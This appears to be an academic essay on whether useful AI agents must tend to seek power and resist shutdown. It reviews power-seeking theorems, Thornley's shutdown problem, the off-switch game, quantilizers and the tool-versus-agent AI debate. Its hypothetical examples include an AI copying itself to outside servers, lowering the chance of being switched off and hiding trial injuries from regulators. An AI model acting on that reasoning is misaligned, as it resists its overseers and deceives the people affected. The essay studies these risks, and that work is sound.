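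The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" notes that trained systems are rarely optimal, that developers try to choose good reward functions, and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. It also gives no formal account of when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

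This work is relevant mainly to the same-cognition form of the claim, because it concerns which courses of action serve a goal, not how an AI acquires one. It makes precise the intuition behind the imagined list of cancer plans, in which most of the plans that worked involved gaining power. It does not address whether a useful AI must be an optimal long-term planner.

### From possible goals to likely ones

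Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the result to trained agents, which makes their work relevant to the training form of the claim. Thorstad (2026) sets out their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the situations the agent met. The agent then faces a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. Any reward function that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training just as well, and it favours carrying on if the agent is patient enough. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions that fit the training favour shutdown.

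Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal chances. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake is more likely to walk away than to steal it. People apply what they have learned to similar cases, and so do modern AI models. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker where an agent's training contained little that resembled a shutdown request, and Thorstad accepts that it would be sensible to include more shutdown requests in training.

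*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also by Thorstad, argues that the leading defences of the power-seeking argument prove less than the argument needs. In one objection to Turner's counting method, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 end states, the rest of the world has three, and rewards are independent and random, the best state will be in Dreamland 97% of the time. Either developers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

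A supporter could answer that we should count only the states that the agent's goal distinguishes between. A goal about curing patients distinguishes between many futures in the outside world but hardly any in Dreamland. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the agent's goals are about, which the theorem was supposed to leave open.

Thorstad also separates three claims: power might help with many goals, agents might therefore seek it, and they might seek so much that people permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner's theorems support the first claim and, on strong assumptions, part of the second, but not the third. Counting how many rearrangements of an agent's values would be harmful does not help either, because a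 person who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her was not close to having those preferences reversed.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a more limited version of the idea. It drops the assumption that agents collect rewards over time. Instead, an agent at position *t* can bring about any of a set *L*(*t*) of probability distributions over final outcomes. If *L*(*t*) contains everything in *L*(*t′*) and more, then *t* gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely, but not certain, to choose *t* over *t′*. If *t* expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose *t*. Survival usually counts as more power by this definition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get much the same result as a dead one.

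Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose when there are more than two outcomes. With four outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster does better in the first position, where it can rule out the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is more powerful for every agent.

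Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent could get nearly all of it, since being able to bring about almost any outcome makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Power is a worse guide to the behaviour of an AI that is developing the treatment for a billion people while surrounded by regulators and rival companies. Large gains in power would be risky for it, and many would make it lose the cooperation it needs.

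J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, also studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias in their choices, though not a guarantee. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, the agents were biased towards keeping their current desires and having more choices later, and Gallow concluded that the odds of an agent promoting its own survival were no better than even. These odds are lower than the three in four of the junction example because they depend on how the random goals are drawn. Gallow has also argued that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

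Clark tries to avoid random goals altogether. In a simplified version of the argument, an agent left alone would achieve its goal with probability *x*, and people will stop it with probability *p*. Its chance of success is (1 − *p*)*x*, so a smaller *p* helps whatever the goal is. This is why placing copies of the AI on outside servers raised the chance of success in the invented table for the treatment. Clark adds that a kind goal would not remove the advantage of a smaller *p*. An AI that cared about human welfare would have a reason not to kill anyone, but it could still influence the few people who control the off switch.

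The formula gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Clark accepts that an agent with no worthwhile way to reduce *p* has only a regret, not an incentive. The argument also assumes that the agent sees no value in correction. An agent that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them in charge. None of these theorems predicts how often existing models resist shutdown, which has to be measured by experiment.

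### What avoiding exploitation implies

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they give each outcome a number *u* and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average *u*. Coherence arguments try to justify this assumption. Suppose an agent will pay a pound to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and another to swap the plum for the apple. After three trades it has the same apple and three pounds less. Yudkowsky has argued that training tends to remove this sort of waste, so highly trained agents will look like maximisers of expected utility.

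A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connects consistency with utility. If an agent's preferences between gambles are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy a further condition called independence, then there is some *u* for which

the agent weakly prefers *A* to *B* exactly when E[*u* | *A*] ≥ E[*u* | *B*].

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, argued in 2018 that this implies very little about pursuing goals. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility perfectly if *u* is 1 for every history in which it twitches on schedule and 0 for every other history. The robot poses no threat. The argument from coherence to danger requires *u* to depend on something like money or the number of patients treated, and coherence alone gives no reason to think it will.

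The philosopher Adam Bales later concluded that the argument from exploitation fails. An agent loses nothing from a bad series of trades if nobody offers it those trades. The decision theorist Elliott Thornley has pointed out that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

An agent that manages a factory for years needs to avoid wasting the factory's money, so it is reasonable to expect some consistency about the factory's targets. That expectation comes from the task, as in Soares's argument about long projects, and the theorem adds little to it.

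### Patience and the off switch

Thornley's own theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) come closer to the inseparability claim because usefulness is one of his requirements for the agent. It must shut down when someone presses a button, not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. His results concern agents that can affect the chance that someone presses the button.

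Thorstad lists the six assumptions behind the first theorem. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive. It prefers higher chances of better results, treats equally good results as interchangeable, and plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it is indifferent to tampering with the button as such and cares only about what follows. Let *U* be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and *P* what it expects if somebody does. Then

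if the agent prefers *U* to *P*, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers *P* to *U*, it will try to cause it.

For example, suppose the agent values *U* at 10 and *P* at 2, and can reduce the chance that the button will be pressed from 50% to 10%. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and interfering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Designers could try to make *U* and *P* exactly equal, but then a slight improvement to either would give the agent a reason to interfere again.

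Thornley also proved that patience trades off against willingness to accept shutdown. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button. A simplified case shows why. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day and values each day's reward at δ times the previous day's. If shutdown tonight would end its rewards for good, then avoiding it is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) units today. The same δ determines how much the agent cares about finishing a project in five years:

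| δ per day | Most it would give up today to avoid shutdown | Value today of one unit in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9 days' reward | Practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99 days' reward | About 1/90,000,000 |
| 0.999 | 999 days' reward | 0.16 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 days' reward | 0.83 |

An agent patient enough to work towards treating a billion people in five years would also give up years of reward to keep running. If it were impatient enough to barely resist shutdown, it would have almost no reason to work on the project. Of the mathematical results, this comes closest to proving that usefulness and danger go together.

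However, the trade-off applies only to agents that care about the final result, and the hourly reviews suggested in the 2023 exchange might produce agents that don't. The theorem therefore supports the training form of the claim to the extent that developers need to reward agents for distant results, but it does not establish whether they need to.

Thorstad has a different objection, that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. An AI that cares about people's wishes might similarly prefer to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong.

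Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the second point into mathematical form in 2017, in what they called the off-switch game. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If a person who can tell good plans from bad ones makes the decision, the bad plan never happens and the average rises to 7. In symbols, where *W* is the plan's uncertain worth,

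E[max(*W*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*W*], 0).

An AI that wants what the person wants therefore does at least as well by leaving the off switch alone.

The result depends on how often the person is wrong and how confident the AI is in its plan. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 7 − 13*e*, which beats going ahead if *e* is below about 46%. If the AI is instead 99% sure that its plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and letting the person decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the AI should defer only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. The more confident the AI is, the more reliable the person has to be for deferring to be worthwhile. An AI that is certain its plan is good is Clark's agent, which sees no value in correction.

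Thorstad concludes that Thornley's first theorem does not show that an AI would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but is not dangerous. He is right that the theorem needs a further assumption about how little the AI cares about people's wishes. But an AI that stops only if it cares about those wishes is less reassuring than one that stops regardless, because developers would have to know that it still cared after training.

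### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes building agents with incomplete preferences, which would have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in a ten-minute run, but it would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the longer run as soon as it contained one more coin, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference. Since it never prefers *U* to *P* when they differ in length, it has no reason under his first theorem to interfere with the button.

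Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way in small grid worlds, as Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. The researchers measured Neutrality, which is highest when every available length is equally likely:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the game has length *l*. They also measured Usefulness, which compares the coins the agent collects at each length with the most it could have collected at that length:

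Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (coins expected at length *l* ÷ most coins possible at length *l*).

The agents came close to the best possible score on both. Thorstad objects that an agent can score well on Usefulness and still lose a lot. Suppose the best short game yields one coin and the best long game yields ten. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects ten coins, while a neutral agent lengthens it only half the time and averages 5.5, yet still gets full marks for Usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

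The agent in this example collects at least half of the coins it could have when there are two possible lengths, but with ten it might lose almost nine-tenths. The loss arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs. If the company's engineers kept the servers going, a neutral agent might do nearly as much for the treatment project as an ordinary one. A neutral agent that had to renew its own computing contract every month would have no reason to do so. How much usefulness is lost matters to the competition form of the claim, and grid worlds are too simple to show how large the loss would be in a business.

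Other theorists have turned to incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act and requires that the agent's preferences over acts and over instructions be independent of each other. Clark concedes that agents like Thornley's fall outside the argument in *The Veto Variable*, which assumes complete preferences.

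So an agent can, at least in principle, pursue goals competently without a reason to resist shutdown. But this does not address the same-cognition form of the claim. If the three plans for the treatment all take five years, a neutral agent still ranks them by their results. It would have no reason to place copies of itself on outside servers just to run longer, but it would still rather omit the liver injuries than report them.

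### Sampling plans from a trusted source

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits the search itself. It starts with a source of plans that people already trust, such as a company's experienced staff, and a score for each plan. It then picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of the source's plans, rather than taking the plan with the highest score. With *q* = 0.01, this is roughly like asking the staff for 100 plans and using the best.

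The safety guarantee follows in two lines. Let *B*(*x*) be the probability that the source produces plan *x*. The quantilizer picks *x* with probability *B*(*x*)/*q* if it is in the best fraction, and never picks it otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so for any measure of harm *c* that is never negative,

expected harm = Σ *Q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *B*(*x*)*c*(*x*),

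where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks *x*. In words, expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the harm expected from the source. The designers don't have to say what counts as harm, which avoids the difficulty of writing rules that a clever plan can get around. They do need to know that the source rarely produces harmful plans.

Suppose one source plan in a million causes a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough, if the best plan in a hundred is good enough. Now suppose that the disease is so difficult that only one source plan in 100 million would work, and that the score always puts the working plans at the top:

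| *q* | Upper bound on the chance of disaster | Chance that the chosen plan works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 | 1 |

To be confident of getting a working plan, the company has to set *q* near one in 100 million, where the bound is 100. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The bound already guarantees nothing once the chance of success reaches 1%.

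This is a precise version of the worry about searching far beyond human plans, but losing the guarantee does not prove that the search is dangerous. If harmful plans are no more common among the plans that work than among the rest, the chance of disaster is still one in a million. If the only plans that work are the ones that hide the liver injuries, harm is certain. The bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on how rare harm is in the source and how selective the quantilizer is, so finding out which case applies requires looking at the plans.

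Taylor also proved that if designers know only the source's average harm, no other way of choosing plans gives a higher expected score with the same guarantee. To do better, they need more information or a better source. If experts on the disease produced a working plan one time in a thousand, and were as unlikely as the original source to cause a disaster, the company could set *q* to 0.001 and keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 1,000. The defenders of Scientist AI instead look for a guarantee in how they would train their predictor.

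Splitting the task into stages could also help. Suppose there are four stages, and at each one source proposal in 100 is good enough. A complete plan made from unselected proposals would work only one time in 100 million, but the company could use *q* = 0.01 at every stage. If one proposal in a million is harmful at each stage, the total chance of harm is at most 4 in 10,000. This works only if people can score each stage separately and the harm lies in a single stage. The shortened drug trial fails the second condition, because stopping early and submitting a complete file may each be reasonable on its own. When the harm lies only in the combination, the bound has to cover all four selections together, so the effective *q* is again one in 100 million.

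## Tool AI and the pull of competition

A quantilizer limits how hard a system searches for plans. An older proposal allows the search but removes the system's power to act on what it finds. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had hardly discussed whether it could be a tool.

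### A map application for every problem

Karnofsky's example of tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. The program isn't instructed to get the driver to accept a route, so misleading the driver would not help it do its job.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of this part of his critique, presents the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise a quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool reports *A* to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and some other actions that would score well. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all existing software the calculation is a separate step,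 so programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

He meant a tool with no goals of its own, which people would not need to lock up. The institute's writers usually discussed oracles, which are AIs that have their own goals and that people lock in a box and force to answer questions. IBM's Watson could play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by speaking its answers, but as a tool, the same program could list its best candidates with a score for each.

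Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of how artificial general intelligence would work, because most software already worked that way. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them. A general tool could help people design a safe agent, since they could inspect its reasoning and test proposed goals on it without fear of deliberate deception.

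Some critics objected to Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and report what other data would be useful. Once people had seen that its requests were sensible, they could let it collect certain kinds of data on its own. Other critics expected the first general AI to come from a program rewriting itself. Karnofsky replied that people could run such a process for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end.

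He conceded more in answering a third objection, that rival groups would build agents to gain power quickly. He wrote that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore the institute's safety research, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He treated the pressure to build agents as an enforcement problem, and it didn't change his view of what tools could do.

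In the treatment project, Karnofsky's tool would still rank the plan with copies on outside servers first, since printing a plan doesn't remove its harmful steps. But the company would see the honest plan further down the list and could choose it. That protection would work only if the report mentioned the liver injuries prominently enough for a busy manager to notice.

### What the report would have to explain

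Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He listed four parts of Karnofsky's design that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to find good plans without checking every possible plan, and one to explain the result.

Finding good plans already takes some care in route planning. A common method called weighted A\* gives each partial route the score

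*f* = *g* + *w* × *h*,

where *g* is the distance covered so far, *h* is an estimate of the distance left that is never too high, and *w* is a number of at least 1. The program extends the route with the lowest score first. A larger *w* usually makes the search faster, but the program may then return a route up to *w* times as long as the shortest. If the shortest route is 100 km and *w* is 1.5, the driver could get anything up to 150 km, and the details of the algorithm determine which. This hardly matters on roads. For a problem like inventing a drug, Yudkowsky expected the answer to depend on which plans the algorithm found easy to invent as well as on what the user had asked for.

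He also doubted that a very capable tool would look much like a route finder. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves a Rubik's Cube from any position in at most 20 moves. An AI that improved on work like that would have to do original research and write its own programs, even if it only printed the moves for the user.

The AI's explanation might not help people check its advice. Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, too many for a person to review. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gives people a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can check that the protein will fold as predicted. The example is dated because chemists can now check the predicted shape with AlphaFold, then make the protein and test it. People can sometimes use one tool to check another, but they have no comparable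 tool for checking a plan to win over a health ministry.

Designers might require the tool to give answers that people understand, but then they have to decide how to score the explanations. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of someone who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and getting rid of the disease costs nothing. To prevent this, another reader suggested having the program plan for an imaginary user who only carries out instructions, and then show that plan to the real user. The program would no longer choose its words for their effect on the user.

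The remedy works only if planning and presentation are separate, as they were in Karnofsky's two short programs. They aren't separate in today's chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, so training selects words for their effect on a reader. A chatbot that only answers questions is still a tool in terms of what it can do, but it isn't quite the kind Karnofsky described.

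Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software makes suggestions. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without displaying a recommendation. Users notice the programs that make suggestions and forget the rest. This is a good objection to Karnofsky's prediction about what people would build by default, but a weaker one to the design itself, because a fuel controller does one narrow job that engineers have tested thoroughly. Yudkowsky left open whether a tool might be the best choice. He argued only that it wasn't the obvious one and that building it safely would take the same expertise as building a safe agent.

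### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now took the institute's concerns much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains why at greater length. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers ignored the subject because they had a strong argument against it, probably the one about tools. After he moved to San Francisco and met more of them, he found that most had no particular argument and weren't interested. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no researchers answer it by distinguishing tools from agents.

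That was evidence about researchers more than about tools, but Karnofsky also had a technical reason. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it hard to see how a program had reached its answer. His 2012 design depended on a programmer being able to find the point in the code where calculation ends and action begins. A neural network that learns by trial and error to produce good actions may have no such point. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had potential, but he now saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

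He later added a reason involving customers. In the essay on Cold Takes, someone tells an AI assistant to buy "a great TV for a great price". The assistant can browse the web and spend a limited amount of the person's money. It might compare shops, but it could also email sellers, haggle with them, or mislead them about a rival offer. A tool would return a list of televisions and leave the haggling to the customer.

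### The cost of waiting for people

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes a more detailed case that tools will lose out to agents. He predicts that users and developers will keep turning tools into agents. He argues that agents will be worth more because they act without waiting for people, and that they will also become more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. Let *h* be the share of the original time that people's part takes, and suppose the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. Then the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

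1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* gets, this can never exceed 1/*h*:

| People's share of the original time | Speed-up if the machine's part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it is 1,000 times faster | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In Gwern's example, a share-trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. A competitor without a supervisor benefits fully from every improvement in its machines. The disadvantage of keeping people involved therefore grows as AI improves.

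People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions, and their choices still helped the team win. According to Gwern, from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. This is unusually clean evidence for the competition form of the claim, because it compares the same kind of program with and without human control. But chess has an agreed definition of winning, and a winning move doesn't hurt anyone outside the game.

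The same formula favours tools when most of the delay comes from something other than human review. Suppose clinical trials take 80% of the treatment project's time, the AI's work takes 15% and human review takes 5%. If the AI's part became instantaneous, the project would take 85% as long as before. Removing human review as well would cut this to 80%, which is about 6% less time. A company might readily accept this delay to avoid hiding liver injuries from a regulator. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop people from adopting agents in some places, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

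Gwern also uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. Google Maps sends millions of drivers along the routes it displays, which changes the traffic it then has to predict. He assumes that Google constantly tests different versions and keeps the ones people use more. Gwern calls the system a "secret agent" because, as a whole, it takes actions, observes their effects and adjusts to increase a reward, even though each driver sees only a suggestion.

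YouTube is a better example because the change was deliberate. Its old system predicted which video a user would watch next. Engineers replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to account for what happened after each recommendation. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could lead users towards a different state rather than offer them familiar things. Like the old system, the new one only makes suggestions, so a system can leave every decision to people and still steer them if its developers train it on what people do next.

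### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always choose to do nothing but answer. If *T* is the set of possible tools, *A* the larger set of possible agents, and *V* measures performance, then

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

This is true but not very informative by itself. The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. The two may be equal, and no developer knows how to build either. Gwern himself adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful.

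He then argues that the gap is large in practice, because a system that chooses what to compute and what to learn from can learn much faster. Suppose researchers want to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If measurements were perfect, a program that learns from randomly chosen doses would need about 1,000 results. A program that picks each new dose halfway between the highest safe one and the lowest toxic one would need about ten, because every test halves the remaining range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, reducing the error to ε takes roughly log₂(1/ε) tests when the program chooses the doses this way, compared with roughly 1/ε when they are random.

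Gwern finds such choices at every level of machine learning. Attention mechanisms let a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Other methods choose how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on next, or how to design the network itself. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions missing from its human examples. A program trained only on expert games can also fail badly when an opponent makes a move so bad that no expert would have tried it.

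Most of these choices are very different from the kind of agency that makes people worry about AI. GPT-3 uses attention in every layer, yet Ngo could still cite it as a system that reasoned without being much of an agent. Choosing which example to study next gives a program no influence over its operators. AlphaGo's millions of practice games took place inside a computer, so nobody had to approve its moves or live with the consequences. Gwern's evidence shows that learning improves when a system can choose, but not that the choices have to affect the outside world.

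Karnofsky's tool could get some of the same benefit by recommending experiments for people to run. A pharmacologist can easily approve ten doses one after another, and would want to if patients were receiving them. The method fails when learning takes millions of attempts, as it does for a robot hand learning to grip, unless the developers have a good simulator. Nobody has a good simulator of a health ministry or of a factory that has lost its supplier. Gwern's argument is strongest for these parts of the treatment project, because an AI can get better at handling them only through practice or by studying the records of people who have handled them.

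### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. People ask it for the best plan they can carry out with their resources, which include the AI itself. A plan that uses the AI well will usually beat one that doesn't, and the advantage grows with the AI's ability. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this indirectly, by having people consult the tool at every step and follow its advice.

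One reader objected that a tool will stop if it is told to work out a plan and then stop. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that the plan could still describe an agent for people to build. He accepted that his argument was certain only in a toy example and that he did not know how far it applied to real systems.

If the company asks how to reach a billion patients sooner, "let the AI write to the hospitals directly" is sensible advice. The managers can see what they would be agreeing to, and they might well agree. They would probably have had the idea themselves. Armstrong's argument is that agents are often more effective and that an honest tool would report this. It does not assume that the tool has a hidden wish to escape.

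In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect developers to build AI systems that plan towards objectives and understand their own position in the world. First, many valuable tasks seem to require such systems. Second, with the available techniques, training one might be the most efficient way to get an ability, even when customers wanted only the ability. Third, planning might appear as a by-product in any sufficiently sophisticated system. He estimated an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems if they became feasible by 2070.

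The argument from usefulness supports the competition form of the inseparability claim, and the argument about techniques supports the training form. The by-product argument would be the most troubling for tool AI, because it applies even to developers who set out to build a tool. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, could imitate agents. Its imitations show that a predictor can learn patterns of goal-seeking behaviour from its data. But GPT-3 imitated an agent when a prompt called for one and stopped when the prompt changed, so a developer who wanted a tool could still have used it as one.

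### Prediction and narrow systems

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered Gwern in 2023. He agreed that people would build agents and that humans need not always be involved, but he thought that training a large model to predict fixed data was the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. He compared such a model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing power used to build GPT-3.5. The training that made it a useful chatbot was a small addition. On this view, agents and tools will specialise, and most of the intelligence will be in a component that pursues no goals.

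Barak's figure describes a model from 2022, and developers have since added far more reinforcement learning. The share of computing power is also a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of training might determine what a model does with a large amount of knowledge. His account still weakens Gwern's claim that the most intelligent systems must be agents throughout. It is less reassuring about competition, because if an adapter takes little computing power to train, a company that sells only the predictor cannot easily prevent a customer from adding one. The design for Scientist AI starts from a similar separation between predictor and adapter.

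Narrow systems offer a different reply, since they are already useful without posing the danger at issue. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without forming plans about anyone. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. It learned by reinforcement learning, and its developers could let it search as hard as they liked because its only actions are steps in a proof. It cannot persuade the checker to accept a wrong one. Together with a second program for geometry, AlphaProof scored at silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

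AlphaProof is evidence against any version of the inseparability claim that covers all difficult search. But a proof checker can test AlphaProof's results easily and reliably, and most of the treatment project has no such test. A proof checker can't be used to find out whether a drug trial stopped a month too early. AlphaFold could help find the drug and software could help schedule the deliveries, but people would still have to do the work between those steps, such as deciding what to try when a factory closes.

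A company could buy a separate program for every such job. Bostrom, in a passage that Gwern quotes, thought this impractical because a modern economy contains too many tasks and they change before anyone can finish writing the software. He was thinking of programs that people write by hand. A language model can now draft a specialised program in minutes, which makes the approach more practical than it seemed in 2014. But the approach then relies on a general system to write the specialised programs. Whether a collection of limited AI services could replace a general agent is a separate dispute.

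### What companies have built

By 2023 chatbots were common enough for people to start judging the two sides' predictions. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like ChatGPT so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed. One thought both camps had been fairly wrong, since AI had become much more general than the supporters of tool AI expected while remaining extremely unlike an agent. Another thought the industry was heading for the agents that MIRI had feared. He would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions on their own.

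He waited less than five years. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software on a programmer's computer, the following month. Models have since taken on the many-hour tasks that METR measures. Gwern's forecast of what companies would build has clearly been more accurate than Karnofsky's from 2012.

The products do not fit neatly into either man's categories. Operator asked for approval before steps such as placing an order, and Claude Code by default asks before it changes a file or runs most commands. Both plan and act like agents but leave some decisions to people, as a tool would. Claude Code also has a setting that turns these questions off, and the setting's name includes the word "dangerously". Users face the pressure Gwern described when they choose how often to be interrupted.

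Karnofsky's prediction was partly right, because the agents came from general predictors that were first useful as tools. One reader of West's post on LessWrong saw an advantage in this order. MIRI had long illustrated the difficulty of alignment with a magic broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make as sure as possible that the cauldron is full. A robot built around a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, because it has learned from human writing what people mean by such a request. If so, competition may push developers towards agents that are less dangerous than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind in 2012. The reader still thought worries about deception and power-seeking were valid.

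Products like Operator and Claude Code show that developers have moved toward agents, but they provide little evidence about whether tools would have been good enough. Customers might choose an agent because it does better work, or only because their competitors have one. To find out, we would need to estimate how much performance is lost when a given restriction makes a system safer. A company could give the same model to two similar teams, let it act alone in one and only advise in the other, and compare the time taken, the quality of the results and the harm done. I expect the loss to be small for choosing a drug dose and large for repairing thousands of failed software tests, where a person would have to approve every attempt.

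 The answer could thus differ from one job to the next, and a single verdict on tools may not exist.

Some recent advocates of tools accept that buyers will not choose them without regulation. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a highly capable but narrow program like AlphaFold, or a general assistant that does little by itself. To prevent the full combination, he proposes legal limits on the computing power used for AI and strict liability for developers who combine all three anyway. Karnofsky called for similar enforcement in 2012 but was less specific about what to forbid.

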